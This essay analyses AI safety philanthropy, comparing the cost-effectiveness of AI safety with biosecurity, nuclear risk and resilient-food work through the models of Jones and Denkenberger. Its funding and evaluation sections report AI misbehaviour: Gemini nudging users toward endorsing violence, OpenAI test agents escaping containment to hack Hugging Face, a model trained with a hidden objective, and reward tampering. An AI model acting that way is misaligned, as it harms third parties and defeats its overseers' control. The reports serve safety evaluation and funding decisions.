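Campaign money may not fill the gap that Dickens described. His two main proposals for reducing the risk from misaligned AI were talking to policymakers about the danger and writing legislation, and neither requires winning an election. The expected windfall may also miss other areas. According to Transformer, Anthropic's employees are likely to favour evaluations, alignment research and pragmatic governance, and unlikely to give much to groups such as PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI.

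Small funding gaps remain even in technical work. Founders Pledge recommends $500,000 for a team at FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, that tests whether models will manipulate people. The team found that Google's Gemini would try to talk users into endorsing mass violence, although it refused when asked directly. Such a project can evidently be short of money even in a field with well over a billion dollars. It is harder to know how many such projects exist, and a donor with $500 million would need a thousand of this size.

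#### Problems that remain if AI is safe

MacAskill favors work in areas that "AI safety" doesn't normally cover, including the welfare of AI systems that might be conscious, the use of AI by a small group to seize power, AI-driven persuasion and the governance of space. He considers these and similar areas at least as important as technical alignment and pandemics. He says recruiting people into them would be "generally more valuable than marginal technical safety or safety-related governance work".

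MacAskill's evidence of neglect concerns people more than money. AI safety has fellowships that train newcomers, and some employers offer starting packages worth about $1 million a year, including shares. Most of the areas on his list offer newcomers almost no way to enter the field. He suggests that about 15% of people in effective altruism should work on causes outside its traditional ones for now, rising to 30% or more.

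He makes two concessions that limit what this means for the next dollar. The first is that the new areas can't yet absorb many people, because they lack organisations to employ them. He compares them with work on AI takeover in about 2014, and expects most people to follow other careers until the areas are ready. The second is that someone who thinks an AI takeover is very likely should find much of his case weak, since almost nothing else would matter as much as preventing it. He adds that some people who worry about takeover more than he does partly agree with him.

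Dickens considered several of the same problems and decided not to prioritize them. He agrees that digital sentience and AI-enabled coups are important, but sees no way to solve them before transformative AI arrives. He and Todd agree that these areas have small budgets but disagree about how tractable they are. Some work in these areas could also do harm. Todd's post suggested that the field paid too little attention to concentrated power, and one reader replied that most attempts to prevent it would spread dangerous technology to more people.

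Dickens makes an exception for animals. He supposes, for illustration, a 20% chance that an AI aligned with human wishes would still be bad for animals, and notes that work on this problem gets less than 5% of AI safety resources. These figures favour funding that work only if the harm to animals would be about as bad as the catastrophes AI safety work is meant to prevent and about as easy to avert, and most donors would want an argument for both assumptions.

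MacAskill's comparison is with the next person to work on AI safety, but Cotra and John would send that person to biosecurity. Biosecurity has a list of things to build, while the first people to work on AI welfare or space governance would have to spend years working out what to do.

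## Can more spending still reduce the risk from AI?

Another doubt about AI safety work is that more money may not reduce the risk much, however large the risk is. In the break-even test, this effect is d, the share of the risk that doubling the budget would remove. If d is close to zero, AI safety is a poor use of money even when its budget is tiny, and if d is negative, more spending increases the risk.

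### Karnofsky's change of mind

Holden Karnofsky was one of the first people to publish this doubt while taking the danger seriously. In a 2010 blog post for GiveWell, he wrote that AI carried "enormous risks and upsides", but that the Singularity Institute was not a strong opportunity for a donor. The Institute, a small charity later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was trying to work out how to make a superintelligent machine "Friendly", meaning that its goals would be compatible with human ones.

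Karnofsky gave his reasons in a 2012 post, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. He imagined that the Institute had built its AI and that 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the argument that it was safe. He still put the chance of disaster above 90%, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them and correct the mistakes.

He also thought the Institute had overlooked a safer design. Google Maps scores possible routes and shows the user the best one, but it doesn't drive the car. An advanced AI built as a "tool" like this could help people work out how to build a safe agent, making the Institute's earlier theory unnecessary. He thought it more than 90% likely that the Institute's distinction between Friendly and unfriendly goals would end up seeming meaningless or unimportant.

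Karnofsky also complained that the Institute had few impressive endorsements and no clear way to measure its progress, and that it had lost $118,803 to theft in 2009, when its budget was $541,080. Luke Muehlhauser, its executive director, reviewed a draft and said that Karnofsky's complaints were generally either correct or ones that the Institute had not answered in clear writing.

Karnofsky nevertheless called the reduction of existential risk a "relatively high-potential cause", and suggested that committed donors put their money in a fund for later grants. He rejected the argument that the Institute deserved support because it was the only group working on an important problem. Good work on a problem is more valuable when little money is spent on it, but that doesn't mean the existing work is good. He thought the Institute's research would most likely have no effect on the risk, and that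 any effect it did have would be to increase the risk.

Four years later, Karnofsky was running Open Philanthropy and had changed his mind. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he called AI an "outstanding philanthropic opportunity" and made it a major priority for the foundation.

His view of the stakes had changed less than his view of the experts. Since 2007 he had accepted that very powerful AI could transform society and might not share human values. But hardly any AI researchers endorsed the Institute's arguments, and he had assumed that they knew of strong objections but weren't bothering to publish them. Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* explains why he dropped this assumption. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he met people who worked on AI and found that most of their colleagues weren't interested in the subject and had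 no particular objections. He had expected AI researchers to ignore or dismiss *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on the danger, but it attracted serious attention, and none of the criticisms he saw used his distinction between tools and agents. Progress in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error to earn rewards, also suggested that agents might be easier to build than transparent tools.

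Karnofsky had also become less strict about feedback. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), he wrote that the history of philanthropy contained many cases of people doing great good mainly by reasoning, even allowing for failures being easier to forget.

Tractability remained his "biggest reservation". He now thought there was at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years, which made it more likely that research on existing methods would still be relevant when the danger came. Researchers could name specific problems, such as how to keep a system that learns by reward from tampering with its reward signal. Even if the first projects failed, they would train people who could do better ones later. But he saw few grants that were ready to be made, and he warned that careless publicity could lead to bad regulation. He had also worried in 2015 that, because of *Superintelligence*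 and a large gift from Elon Musk, the field was already no longer neglected, just as he came to see the case for supporting it.

The 2016 argument showed plausible work to do, which was a reasonable basis for a bet when the field received a few million dollars a year. With a budget that small, the next dollar could be well spent even if doubling the budget removed only a little of the risk. The budget is now around 200 times larger, so donors have more reason to ask what the money has achieved.

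### Jones's model

The economist Charles Jones of Stanford took up a different question in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), which was how much society as a whole should spend. With the population set to 1, the equation for the risk that remains after spending is

δ(x) = (1 − φ)·δ₀ + φ·δ₀·e^(−αx)

Here δ₀ is the chance of extinction if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of that risk that spending can remove, x is the share of GDP spent each year, and α measures how effective the spending is. The first term is the part of the risk that spending cannot remove, and the second is the removable part, which shrinks towards zero as spending grows.

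In the baseline case, the risk is 1%, half of it is removable, and society has ten years to act. Spending one year's GDP would remove half of the removable part, taking the risk from 1% to 0.75%. With these values, Jones finds that the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year, or about $4.6 trillion in the United States, which lowers the risk to 0.67%.

The answer is so large because American agencies value a life at around $10 million. Avoiding a 1% chance of death is therefore worth about $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per head ($85,000). Jones gives no weight to future generations in this calculation.

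#### When the model recommends spending nothing

Spending nothing is best if even the first dollar costs more than it is worth. When x is zero, the slope of the curve shows that each unit of spending lowers the risk by α·φ·δ₀. Let V be the value of the life people would have left after the ten years, measured in years of consumption. The first dollar isn't worth spending if

α · φ · δ₀ · V < 1

Jones simplifies this in two steps. The product φ·δ₀·V is society's willingness to pay to remove all the removable risk, or W, and in the baseline it is about 60% of one year's GDP. The effectiveness α is roughly ξ·T, where ξ is the share of the removable risk that one year's GDP would eliminate and T is the number of years of spending. The condition becomes

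ξ · T · W < 1

The baseline values give 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, so some spending is worthwhile. If the risk were 0.1% instead of 1%, the result would be 0.3 and the best budget would be zero. It would also be zero if spending could remove only a tenth of the risk instead of half.

Jones ran 10 million simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges, such as a risk between 0% and 2%, with spending able to remove anywhere from none to all of it. The best budget was zero in 33.1% of the simulations and averaged about 12% of GDP in the rest, for an overall average of 8.1%. The best budget therefore tends to be either very large or zero, depending heavily on how effectively spending reduces the risk. Jones had no data on this, so the ranges for φ and ξ are assumptions.

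#### A problem with the costs

The T in Jones's condition looks like a mistake. It is there because ten years of spending remove more risk than one, but they also cost ten times as much. The March 2025 draft seems to compare the benefits of all ten years with the cost of one.

Spending a year's GDP would cost each American $85,000 but lower the risk by only a quarter of a percentage point, which is worth $25,000 if a life is valued at $10 million. Jones's recommended programme would cost about $134,000 per person over the decade, for a reduction in risk worth about $33,000. Counting the full cost removes T from the condition, leaving ξ·W < 1. In the baseline, ξ·W is 0.3, or about 0.4 without the simplification, so the best budget is zero on Jones's own central assumptions.

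The case for spending more can still be made after this correction, but it needs other support. The risk may be larger. Jones cites a survey of AI researchers whose median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on the question, and at 5% the first dollar would return about two dollars. Giving weight to future generations would also strengthen the case.

The first few billion dollars may also reduce risk far more than Jones's curve implies. The curve is almost straight at the start, so the growth in AI safety budgets since 2017 would have barely changed the value of the next dollar. Suppose instead that returns are logarithmic, and that doubling a budget of $1.7 billion would remove 2% of a 1% risk. A further billion would then lower the chance of catastrophe by about 0.013 percentage points, about 1,100 times as much as on Jones's curve. Nobody knows which curve is closer to the truth, but the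 choice between them matters more than any number in the model.

#### Why underspending doesn't make AI the best buy

Some readers took Jones's result as a measure of how neglected AI safety is. DT Next's *Future-proofing*, a reprinted New York Times column, compared 1% of American GDP, about $300 billion, with the roughly $100 million the world spent on reducing AI's existential risk in 2024. Impatient_Longtermist (2025), in *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude, or factors of ten), concluded that the United States alone should spend thousands of times more. Growth in philanthropy has since narrowed the gap to a factor of 160 to 200.

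Even if society spends far too little on AI safety, the next dollar might do more good elsewhere. One commenter on that post pointed out that GiveWell's recommended charities save a life for about $5,000, which is 2,000 times less than the $10 million in Jones's calculation. A project could easily pass the government's test and still be a poor choice for a donor who can save lives that cheaply. The post's author agreed, but thought Jones was writing for policymakers, who use the $10 million figure and count only their own citizens.

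The test is also very easy to pass. Even if we count only American lives, at $10 million each, a billion dollars is well spent when it lowers the chance of extinction by about one in 3.4 million, and many kinds of work against many dangers might do that.

Jones notes that the same framework could apply to asteroids or climate change, and he had already used a similar one for Covid-19. With two colleagues, he calculated that society would have paid 28% of GDP to avoid a pandemic that killed 0.44% of the population. If the next dollar returned $5 against AI and $50 against pandemics, society would be spending too little on both, and the dollar should go to pandemics. To show that AI is the best use of the next dollar, someone would have to calculate the return for each risk at today's budgets and compare them.

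### Doubts about what money can do now

#### A few companies and governments decide

A few companies build the most advanced AI systems and choose how to test them. Governments decide whether to restrict those companies. If neither listens to safety researchers, even excellent research will do little to reduce the risk, and donors have no direct way to make them listen.

However, some of the companies now give inside access to organisations that donors have funded. One is METR, a nonprofit that tests whether AI systems could act dangerously on their own. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced philanthropic funding for its tests and for parallel work at RAND, a policy research institute. A year later, Anthropic gave METR drafts of a report arguing that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed very little risk of sabotage. The drafts included passages that Anthropic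 would withhold from the public. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) gave an outside opinion on the argument.

Later reviews show that METR is willing to disagree with the company. METR (2026) found the evidence mostly clear in a February report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. But in May, METR (2026) concluded that another Anthropic report did not adequately support its claims about the risks of AI automating AI research. The report relied partly on a survey of how staff used the company's models, and METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk.

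Outside researchers also investigated the most serious known incident. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their restricted environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI (2026) announced that METR and Redwood Research would assess the models' behavior. TNW reported that Redwood's chief scientist and two METR researchers spent six days at OpenAI. Both they and OpenAI published their findings in August, according to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). By November, OpenAI was monitoring most uses of its models, including every internal use that involved tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

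Donors can't take much credit for that last change, because a company whose agents have just hacked another company has plenty of its own reasons to watch them more closely. Donors more clearly paid for an account of the incident by people OpenAI didn't employ. That account gives governments and the public better information, but it lowers the risk only if someone acts on it.

The companies also control how much outsiders can see. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's report relied substantially on evidence that wasn't public. Access to such evidence can affect what outsiders find. In a 2025 experiment at Anthropic, researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and challenged four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's internal workings and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send it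 questions as an ordinary customer can, failed.

Evaluators who depend on AI companies for access to models can be reluctant to offend them. Elizabeth Barnes, METR's founder, acknowledges in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that the organisation isn't immune from conflicting incentives, since AI companies give it free use of their models. TNW also warns that much of the new money for this work is likely to come from shares in OpenAI and Anthropic, so a fall in the share prices would also cut the budget for examining the two companies.

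Laws can require companies to disclose what they would otherwise keep private. After the governor vetoed SB 1047, California enacted a milder law, SB 53, in September 2025. It makes the largest developers publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents. Its sponsors included Encode and other nonprofits that campaign on AI. In Europe, METR gives technical help to the European AI Office, which oversees the EU's rules for the most capable models. Public concern might have produced similar rules without these groups, and a company can publish a plan that doesn't work. Still, donors have some influence on the companies and governments that matter, though it is small compared with that of investors and customers.

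#### Safety research may speed up AI

Some safety work has made AI more useful, and so more profitable to develop. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. Researchers worried about safety helped develop the method to make AI do what people want. It then became one of the main techniques for turning language models into popular chatbots.

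Donors can also misjudge which organisations will reduce the danger. When Karnofsky surveyed the field in 2016, he mentioned that Musk was putting time and money into OpenAI "and its efforts to mitigate potential risks". OpenAI, then a nonprofit, is now one of the companies leading the race to build more powerful systems.

Acceleration doesn't have to cancel the benefits of safety work. If doubling the safety budget directly removes 2% of the risk, but the resulting faster progress adds back 0.5%, d is 1.5% and the work is still worthwhile. Philanthropic spending on safety is less than 1% of what companies spend on making AI more powerful, so it would hardly speed them up if safety researchers were only as productive as everyone else. This is only partly reassuring, because human feedback cost little to develop and had enormous effects.

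A donor deciding today should ignore whatever acceleration past research has caused, because withholding the next grant won't undo it. The relevant danger is that the new grant will produce another idea like human feedback. A project that makes AI agents reliable enough to sell seems more likely to do that than an investigation of an incident. AI companies also have the most reason to pay for reliability research themselves, so a donor who avoids funding it gives up relatively little.

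#### Nobody can measure how much risk a project removes

If humanity survives the next twenty years, no one will know which grants helped. So donors have to rely on judgement, often the judgement of people who work in the field and want it to grow.

There is good evidence that such judgements can be wrong. METR's *Why donate?* describes a randomised trial in which experienced software developers systematically overestimated how much AI tools helped them. If people misjudge how a tool affects their own daily work, they could easily misjudge how a research project affects the risk of a catastrophe that hasn't happened.

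But d isn't necessarily low just because it is hard to measure. Suppose there is a two-thirds chance that doubling the budget would achieve nothing and a one-third chance that it would remove 6% of the risk. The expected value of d is then 2%, and a donor who wants to do the most expected good should treat it the same as a guaranteed 2%.

The lack of measurement becomes more harmful over time. A business that makes bad products loses customers, but a safety project that achieves nothing may keep its funding for years. Money then moves too slowly from bad projects to good ones, which lowers the value of each doubling of spending. Donors may also come to favour projects with visible results, such as published evaluations, whether or not those projects remove the most risk.

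Karnofsky's complaint that the Institute couldn't test its theories applies much less to the field today. Researchers can study a real failure, the Hugging Face incident, and they can plant a hidden objective in a real model to see whether their methods find it. These tests can expose methods that don't work, but a method that passes could still fail on a more capable system that hides its objectives better. The results therefore provide feedback about today's models but only weak evidence about the ones people fear most.

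#### AI systems may do the research themselves

In 2012 Karnofsky suggested that advanced AI tools could make earlier safety research pointless. That possibility is much closer now. According to METR, Anthropic's February 2026 risk report drew on internal monitoring for signs that automation was speeding up the company's research. METR has since published its own assessment of that speedup, covering October 2026.

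Suppose AI makes safety research ten times cheaper by 2028. A dollar saved until then would buy as much research as ten dollars buy today. If the field's budget stayed at $1.7 billion a year, the field would do more research in 2028 alone than in nine years at present prices, so a research grant made now would contribute only a small part of the eventual total.

This is a reason to delay some grants, but not by itself a reason to favour another cause. Waiting is also risky, because the same AI systems would speed up work on more powerful AI, and the catastrophe could come before the donor spends the money. In its May review, METR criticised Anthropic's argument for missing the possibility of AI research accelerating substantially at an earlier stage than Anthropic assumed. A donor who plans to wait for cheap automated research could make a similar mistake.

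Some work also has to be done early. If AI systems do most of the safety research, people will need ways to check it, because a system with the wrong goals could produce misleading results. Governments need time to pass laws, and outside evaluators need time to negotiate access. The objection is therefore much stronger against research whose results nobody needs for several years than against methods for supervising automated research.

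AI may also make it cheaper to design vaccines, so someone funding that research has a similar reason to wait. But factories still have to make protective masks, and technicians still have to install equipment for detecting pathogens. Faster research doesn't remove those delays, so some biosecurity projects have a stronger case for funding this year.

### The record on nuclear war and pandemics

It would be unfair to demand proof of an averted catastrophe only of AI safety work, since nobody can show that a particular grant prevented a nuclear war either.

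Nuclear work has a more concrete success than anything in AI safety. The Nunn-Lugar programme, which grew partly out of research that philanthropists had supported, helped Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus give up the nuclear weapons they had inherited from the Soviet Union. Inspectors could confirm that the missiles were gone. But this happened in the 1990s, when the governments involved wanted American help, and a donor today can't assume that similar opportunities remain. The smaller results that evaluators credited to MacArthur's programme are much like those of AI safety work. Donors can trace them to the groups they funded but can't tell how much the results reduced the risk.

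In biosecurity, the Gates Foundation, the Wellcome Trust and several governments launched the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations in 2017 to develop vaccines before they were needed. In 2020, the coalition paid for early work on the Moderna and Oxford vaccines against Covid-19. Governments soon supplied far more money, so the vaccines would probably have arrived without the coalition's funding, though perhaps later. Covid-19 was also much less deadly than the engineered pandemics that might threaten civilisation.

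Even so, people can test many defences against a pandemic before one happens. Engineers can measure how many particles a mask stops, and laboratories can check whether a detector finds a new virus in sewage. A good mask would also work against a new airborne pathogen. Researchers can't yet be as definite about how well AI safety methods would work on an AI far more capable than today's. This makes it easier to argue that biosecurity is tractable, although a stockpile of masks wouldn't stop an attacker from trying.

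These differences matter most where the break-even test is close. Using Ord's risk estimates and counting only philanthropic budgets, AI safety would have to be more than three or four times as tractable as pandemic work for the next dollar to do more good in AI safety. The two fields' achievements are no reason to think it is, and if anything they favour pandemic work. Nuclear work would have to be about three times as tractable as AI safety for the next dollar to do as much good, and the best evidence that it is that tractable is thirty years old.

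## What do direct comparisons of cost-effectiveness find?

Very few researchers have used a single model to compare how much good the next dollar would do in AI safety and in work on another danger. In the most detailed attempt, *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes*, Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2022) compared AI safety research with preparing to feed people after smoke or ash blocks the sun.

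A full-scale nuclear war between the United States and Russia could burn enough cities to block sunlight for five to ten years. The world stores about half a year's food, and one estimate in the paper is that five years of darkness would kill about 90% of the people who survived the war. Storing enough food for everyone would be far too expensive. The alternative is "resilient foods", which need little or no sunlight, such as mushrooms, sugar made from plant fibre, seaweed, and protein from bacteria that feed on natural gas. Roughly $100 million would pay for research, pilot plants and plans for producing these foods quickly in an emergency.

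Governments spend billions on nuclear risk, but by 2022 this remedy had received less than $1 million, mostly as volunteers' time. Nearly all of that work came from the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a nonprofit with ties to three of the paper's four authors.

### How the model works

The food half of the model multiplies the yearly chance of a catastrophe, the share of humanity's long-term potential it would destroy, the share of that loss the food programme would prevent, and the number of years the preparations stay useful. It then divides the result by the cost. Lost potential includes extinction, permanent collapse, and milder damage, such as survivors with worse values or a higher chance of later catastrophes.

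The authors filled in the numbers twice. One version combines David Denkenberger's own inputs with a survey of researchers who study global catastrophes. Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, supplied the inputs for the other. These are the averages:

| Input | Survey version | Sandberg's version |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of a full-scale US–Russian nuclear war | 0.6% | 0.5% |
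| Share of humanity's potential it would destroy | 42% | 7% |
| Share of that loss the programme would prevent | 30% | 20% |
| Yearly chance of a sudden 10% fall in world food output | 3% | 0.9% |
| Share of humanity's potential that would destroy | 13% | 0.03% |
| Cost of the programme | $80 million | $40 million |
| Years the preparations stay useful | 20 | 75 |

The AI half is the same in both versions. It adapts a model by Cotton-Barratt, Daniel Dewey and the Oxford Prioritisation Project, and combines two estimates of the risk. The first takes a 16% chance of existential catastrophe from all causes over the next century and attributes about a quarter of it to AI. The second estimates AI risk directly, at 8%. The first gets twice the weight of the second, so the combined AI risk is about 5.5%.

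They then assume that about 500 people will be working on AI safety by the time dangerous systems arrive, and that doubling the work would avert 3% of the bad outcomes. One research career costs $6 million. Five hundred such careers cost $3 billion, which is the level of spending at which the paper values the next dollar. Each new researcher also attracts others, so that adding one today eventually adds 2.3. With logarithmic returns, which account for the factor of 1.44, the reduction in risk per dollar is

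5.5% × 3% ÷ 500 × 1.44 × 2.3 ÷ $6 million ≈ 1.8 in a trillion

A million dollars would therefore lower the chance of an AI catastrophe by about two in a million. This is the break-even formula with one addition, the 2.3. As the authors concede, the addition favors AI safety because it leaves out the cost of paying the extra researchers.

### The results

The paper compares a dollar spent on AI safety at the $3 billion margin with three different dollars spent on food. In the table, a ratio above 1 means the dollar spent on food does more good. The percentage is the share of the model's simulated cases in which food did more good.

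| Dollar spent on food | Survey version | Sandberg's version |
|---|---|---|
| The next one, as of 2022 | 400 (98%) | 100 (99%) |
| The average over the whole programme | 20 (92%) | 10 (97%) |
| The 100-millionth | 6 (84%) | 3 (93%) |

The last ratio is 3 in the paper's text and 4 in its results table, a difference far smaller than the uncertainty in the inputs.

Someone who wants to do the most expected good should look at the ratios, because they reflect how much better one option is as well as how often it is better. Denkenberger and colleagues think the percentages are more robust, since a few extreme cases can move an average a long way, and that seems to have happened here. Multiplying Sandberg's average inputs for nuclear war gives a benefit of about 1.3 in 10 billion per dollar over the whole programme. This is about 70 times the AI figure above, but the published ratio is 10, so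 the simulated average for AI safety must be much higher than its typical value. A likely reason is that the model draws the number of AI researchers from a bell curve that extends almost to zero, and in the rare cases with hardly any researchers, adding one more looks enormously productive.

### Does the model grant that AI is the larger risk?

The survey version's own inputs contradict the authors' explanation of their result, which is that AI is more important than agricultural catastrophes but work on food is more cost-effective because it is so neglected. If that explanation were right, the result would be a clear example of a smaller risk with a better use for the next dollar.

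A 0.6% yearly chance of a war that destroys 42% of humanity's potential is an expected loss of about 0.25% of that potential a year. If the yearly chance stayed the same for a century, the chance of at least one such war would be 45% and the expected loss about 19%. That is more than three times the model's 5.5% risk from AI. The smaller food shortages cause an even larger expected loss, about 0.4% a year. It is therefore unsurprising that, in the survey version, a donor who thinks nuclear war and famine are the larger risk should spend money on reducing them.

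Sandberg's version is a fairer test. His figures imply a loss of about 0.035% a year from nuclear war, or roughly 3% over a century, and the smaller shortages add almost nothing. On these figures, AI is about twice as large a risk, but the 100-millionth dollar still does three times as much good spent on food as on AI.

A twofold difference is still far smaller than the hundredfold difference in Ord's estimates. The paper's 16% total for all existential risks agrees with Ord's, but AI accounts for about 4 percentage points of the paper's total and 10 of Ord's. Using Ord's figures for both AI and nuclear war in Sandberg's version improves the cost-effectiveness of AI safety relative to food about sixtyfold. The 100-millionth dollar would then do about 20 times as much good on AI safety as on food. The first dollars would still do slightly more good on food, but that advantage would disappear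 after roughly another million dollars.

A donor who agrees with Ord about the size of the risks could therefore use this model to justify a small grant to ALLFED, but not the $100 million programme.

### Where the numbers came from

ALLFED sent its survey to 32 researchers and received eight replies. Four came from people affiliated with ALLFED, and two from the paper's authors. The questions also assumed that nuclear war would reduce humanity's potential and that preparation would help. The paper acknowledges all this and says it probably biases the result towards food. It argues that eight opinions are still more varied than the authors' alone.

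The result depends heavily on how the model is structured. An earlier version counted only the chance that civilisation would collapse and never recover, and in it the 100-millionth dollar did about half as much good on food as on AI safety. To include other ways a catastrophe could damage the long-term future, the later version replaced this chain of probabilities with a single estimate of how much of humanity's potential would be lost. The change is reasonable, because a world that recovers from nuclear war might still be worse off. But the single estimate is more likely to be a guess, because it isn't split into parts that people can argue about separately, as the chances of collapse and recovery were.

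The paper's robustness test is also weaker than it sounds. The test changed the most important inputs to pessimistic values until AI safety came out ahead, which took three changes in the survey version and five in Sandberg's. But this was for the next dollar in 2022, where food started out 400 or 100 times as cost-effective. For the 100-millionth dollar in Sandberg's version, lowering only the yearly chance of nuclear war to his pessimistic value of 0.018% puts AI safety ahead, cutting the ratio from 3 to about 0.1. The paper didn't vary the AI inputs, because it took that half of the model from earlier work.

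Those inputs predate today's AI systems and budgets. The paper uses GPT-3, a 2020 language model, as its example of how general AI had become. Its figure for AI safety spending, about $10 million a year, is from 2017.

#### Three evaluations

The Unjournal, which pays experts to evaluate research in public, commissioned three reviews of *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Resilient Foods for Global Catastrophes*, which Taylor (2023) summarised in *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*. Alex Bates, who has worked on cost-effectiveness analysis for ten years, gave the paper an overall rating of 40 out of 100. Anca Hanea, a specialist in expert judgement under uncertainty, gave it 80, and Scott Janzwood, a political scientist, gave it 65. For methods, Bates gave 50 and Hanea 70. Janzwood didn't feel qualified to rate the methods, and he disclosed that Sandberg, a co-author, was a friend who had served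 on his dissertation committee.

Bates disliked using AI safety as the benchmark. A mediocre case for food would look excellent beside a bad enough case for AI, and a reader can't tell whether food comes out ahead because its own case is strong or because the AI case is weak. He would have compared each with doing nothing. A donor choosing between the two does need a direct comparison, but Bates's point explains why the untested AI inputs matter so much.

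He also thought the cost estimate was too low. He found it "prima facie absurd" that $86 million could prevent something like 40% of the harm from a nuclear war, particularly as the model assumes that supply chains survive the war and can deliver the new foods. The authors agreed that their estimate was probably low and said they had since raised it. They added that it covers only preparation before a disaster, and that preparation should make feeding people afterwards much cheaper than relying on stored food.

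Another objection was that if the money buys an invention, the first dollar can't be the most valuable, because the spending achieves nothing until the final dollar. The authors replied that the programme consists of separate pieces, and that some of the early ones are cheap. In the year before their reply, for instance, researchers had made significant progress on working out which foods could feed the most people at the lowest cost. This reply is convincing for the first few million dollars, but it doesn't show that returns are logarithmic all the way to $100 million, and the paper tests no other curve.

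Bates was also puzzled by how the model treats smaller food shortages. It assumes that resilient foods would help poor people who could no longer afford ordinary food. But if the new foods were that cheap during a shortage, companies could profit greatly from them and would have a reason to develop them without donations. This objection could remove much of the survey version's advantage, because about half of its benefit comes from these shortages, but Sandberg's version hardly depends on them.

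Bates called Sandberg's version another survey, with one respondent, and suspected that Sandberg knew the survey results before choosing his numbers. The authors said Sandberg had not seen the survey version's inputs, but accepted that people in such a small field influence one another.

Hanea was more favourable but asked why the model treats the two catastrophes as independent and why nobody had tested other structures. Janzwood was mainly concerned that a policymaker who reads "84% confidence" might imagine a record of past trials, when the number comes from layers of expert opinion. Janzwood suggested adding a verbal scale, with terms such as "high confidence".

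Bates concluded that it would be premature to move money from AI safety to food based on this paper alone. The paper's stated reason for choosing AI safety as the comparison is that many people consider AI the greatest existential risk. Its stated aim is to show the merit of resilient foods and attract new investment, not to redirect money from AI. That is a sensible goal for advocates who want both budgets to grow, but it doesn't help a donor with a fixed sum, who can fund resilient foods only by giving less to something else.

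### Updating the comparison to 2026

In a 2026 comment on the post *Introducing Impact List*, Denkenberger accepted that the figures for the next dollar were out of date, because ALLFED had since spent more money. But he thought the comparison for a programme of hundreds of millions of dollars had changed little, because developments since 2021 had roughly cancelled out.

He thought advanced AI was likely to arrive sooner, which leaves fewer years for food preparations to be useful. But far more than $3 billion now seemed likely to go into AI safety, which lowers the value of the next dollar there. The war in Ukraine had also raised the yearly risk of nuclear war, and AI might raise it further.

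Each of these inputs is a multiplier in the model, so the effect of changing one is easy to calculate. The table starts from the 100-millionth dollar and changes one input at a time. Spending on food remains more cost-effective wherever the ratio is above 1.

| Change | Sandberg's version (originally 3) | Survey version (originally 6) |
|---|---|---|
| AI risk is 10%, as Ord estimates | 1.7 | 3.3 |
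| AI risk is 25%, the middle of Cotra's range | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| Doubling AI safety work averts 12% of bad outcomes, not 3% | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| The food programme costs twice as much | 1.5 | 3 |
| Nuclear war costs 0.1% of the future per century, as Ord estimates | 0.1 | about 3 |
| Food preparations are useful for only 10 years | 0.4 | 3 |
| Nuclear war is twice as likely | 6 | about 9 |
| Total spending on AI safety reaches $20 billion | 20 | 40 |

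The $20 billion is the roughly $3 billion that philanthropists will have given by the end of 2026, plus ten more years of giving at an assumed $1.7 billion a year. It excludes what AI companies spend on their own safety teams. Including that spending would raise the ratios further.

Denkenberger's claim that the changes cancel out is nearly correct in one plausible case. Suppose that advanced AI is ten years away and makes food preparations unnecessary once it arrives. Suppose also that AI safety receives $20 billion by then, the AI risk is 10%, and nuclear war is twice as likely as Sandberg assumed. The ratio in his version is then 2.9, almost exactly what it was in 2022.

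But the result is sensitive to the assumed timing and risk of advanced AI. If advanced AI is five years away, AI safety spending reaches about $11.5 billion and the ratio falls to 0.8. If it is ten years away but the AI risk is 25%, the ratio is 1.2. The survey version favours food in all of these cases, as expected, because famine and nuclear war are the larger risk in that model.

Under Ord's view of nuclear war, AI safety is more cost-effective at the 100-millionth dollar even if its total budget reaches $20 billion. Under Sandberg's view, no single update settles the comparison. The disagreement about how much a nuclear war would damage the long-term future therefore matters more than the growth in AI safety budgets.

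### Loss of electricity

A year before the food paper, the same four authors applied the method to catastrophes that could shut down power grids around the world (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021, *Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry*). The causes they listed include an extreme solar storm, nuclear weapons exploded high in the atmosphere, a coordinated cyberattack, and a pandemic so severe that workers stay at home. Without electricity, fuel and fertiliser production would stop, and stored food would probably run out before anyone could repair the grid.

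The proposed remedies are cheap, costing about $30 million in the version of the model that draws on a poll of the audience at a 2018 effective altruism conference, and $50 million in Sandberg's. For about $5 million of that, ten long-distance shortwave radio stations could broadcast to 4,000 receivers with backup power. About 80% of the world's people could reach a receiver within a day without motor transport. The rest of the money would go on plans and tested instructions for getting clean water, farming with hand tools and hitching cars to large animals.

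| Dollar spent on preparing for the loss of electricity | Poll version | Sandberg's version |
|---|---|---|
| The next one, as of 2021 | 5,000 (over 99%) | 20 (99%) |
| The average over the whole programme | 100 (95%) | 0.2 (76%) |
| The last one | 20 (88%) | 0.05 (50%) |

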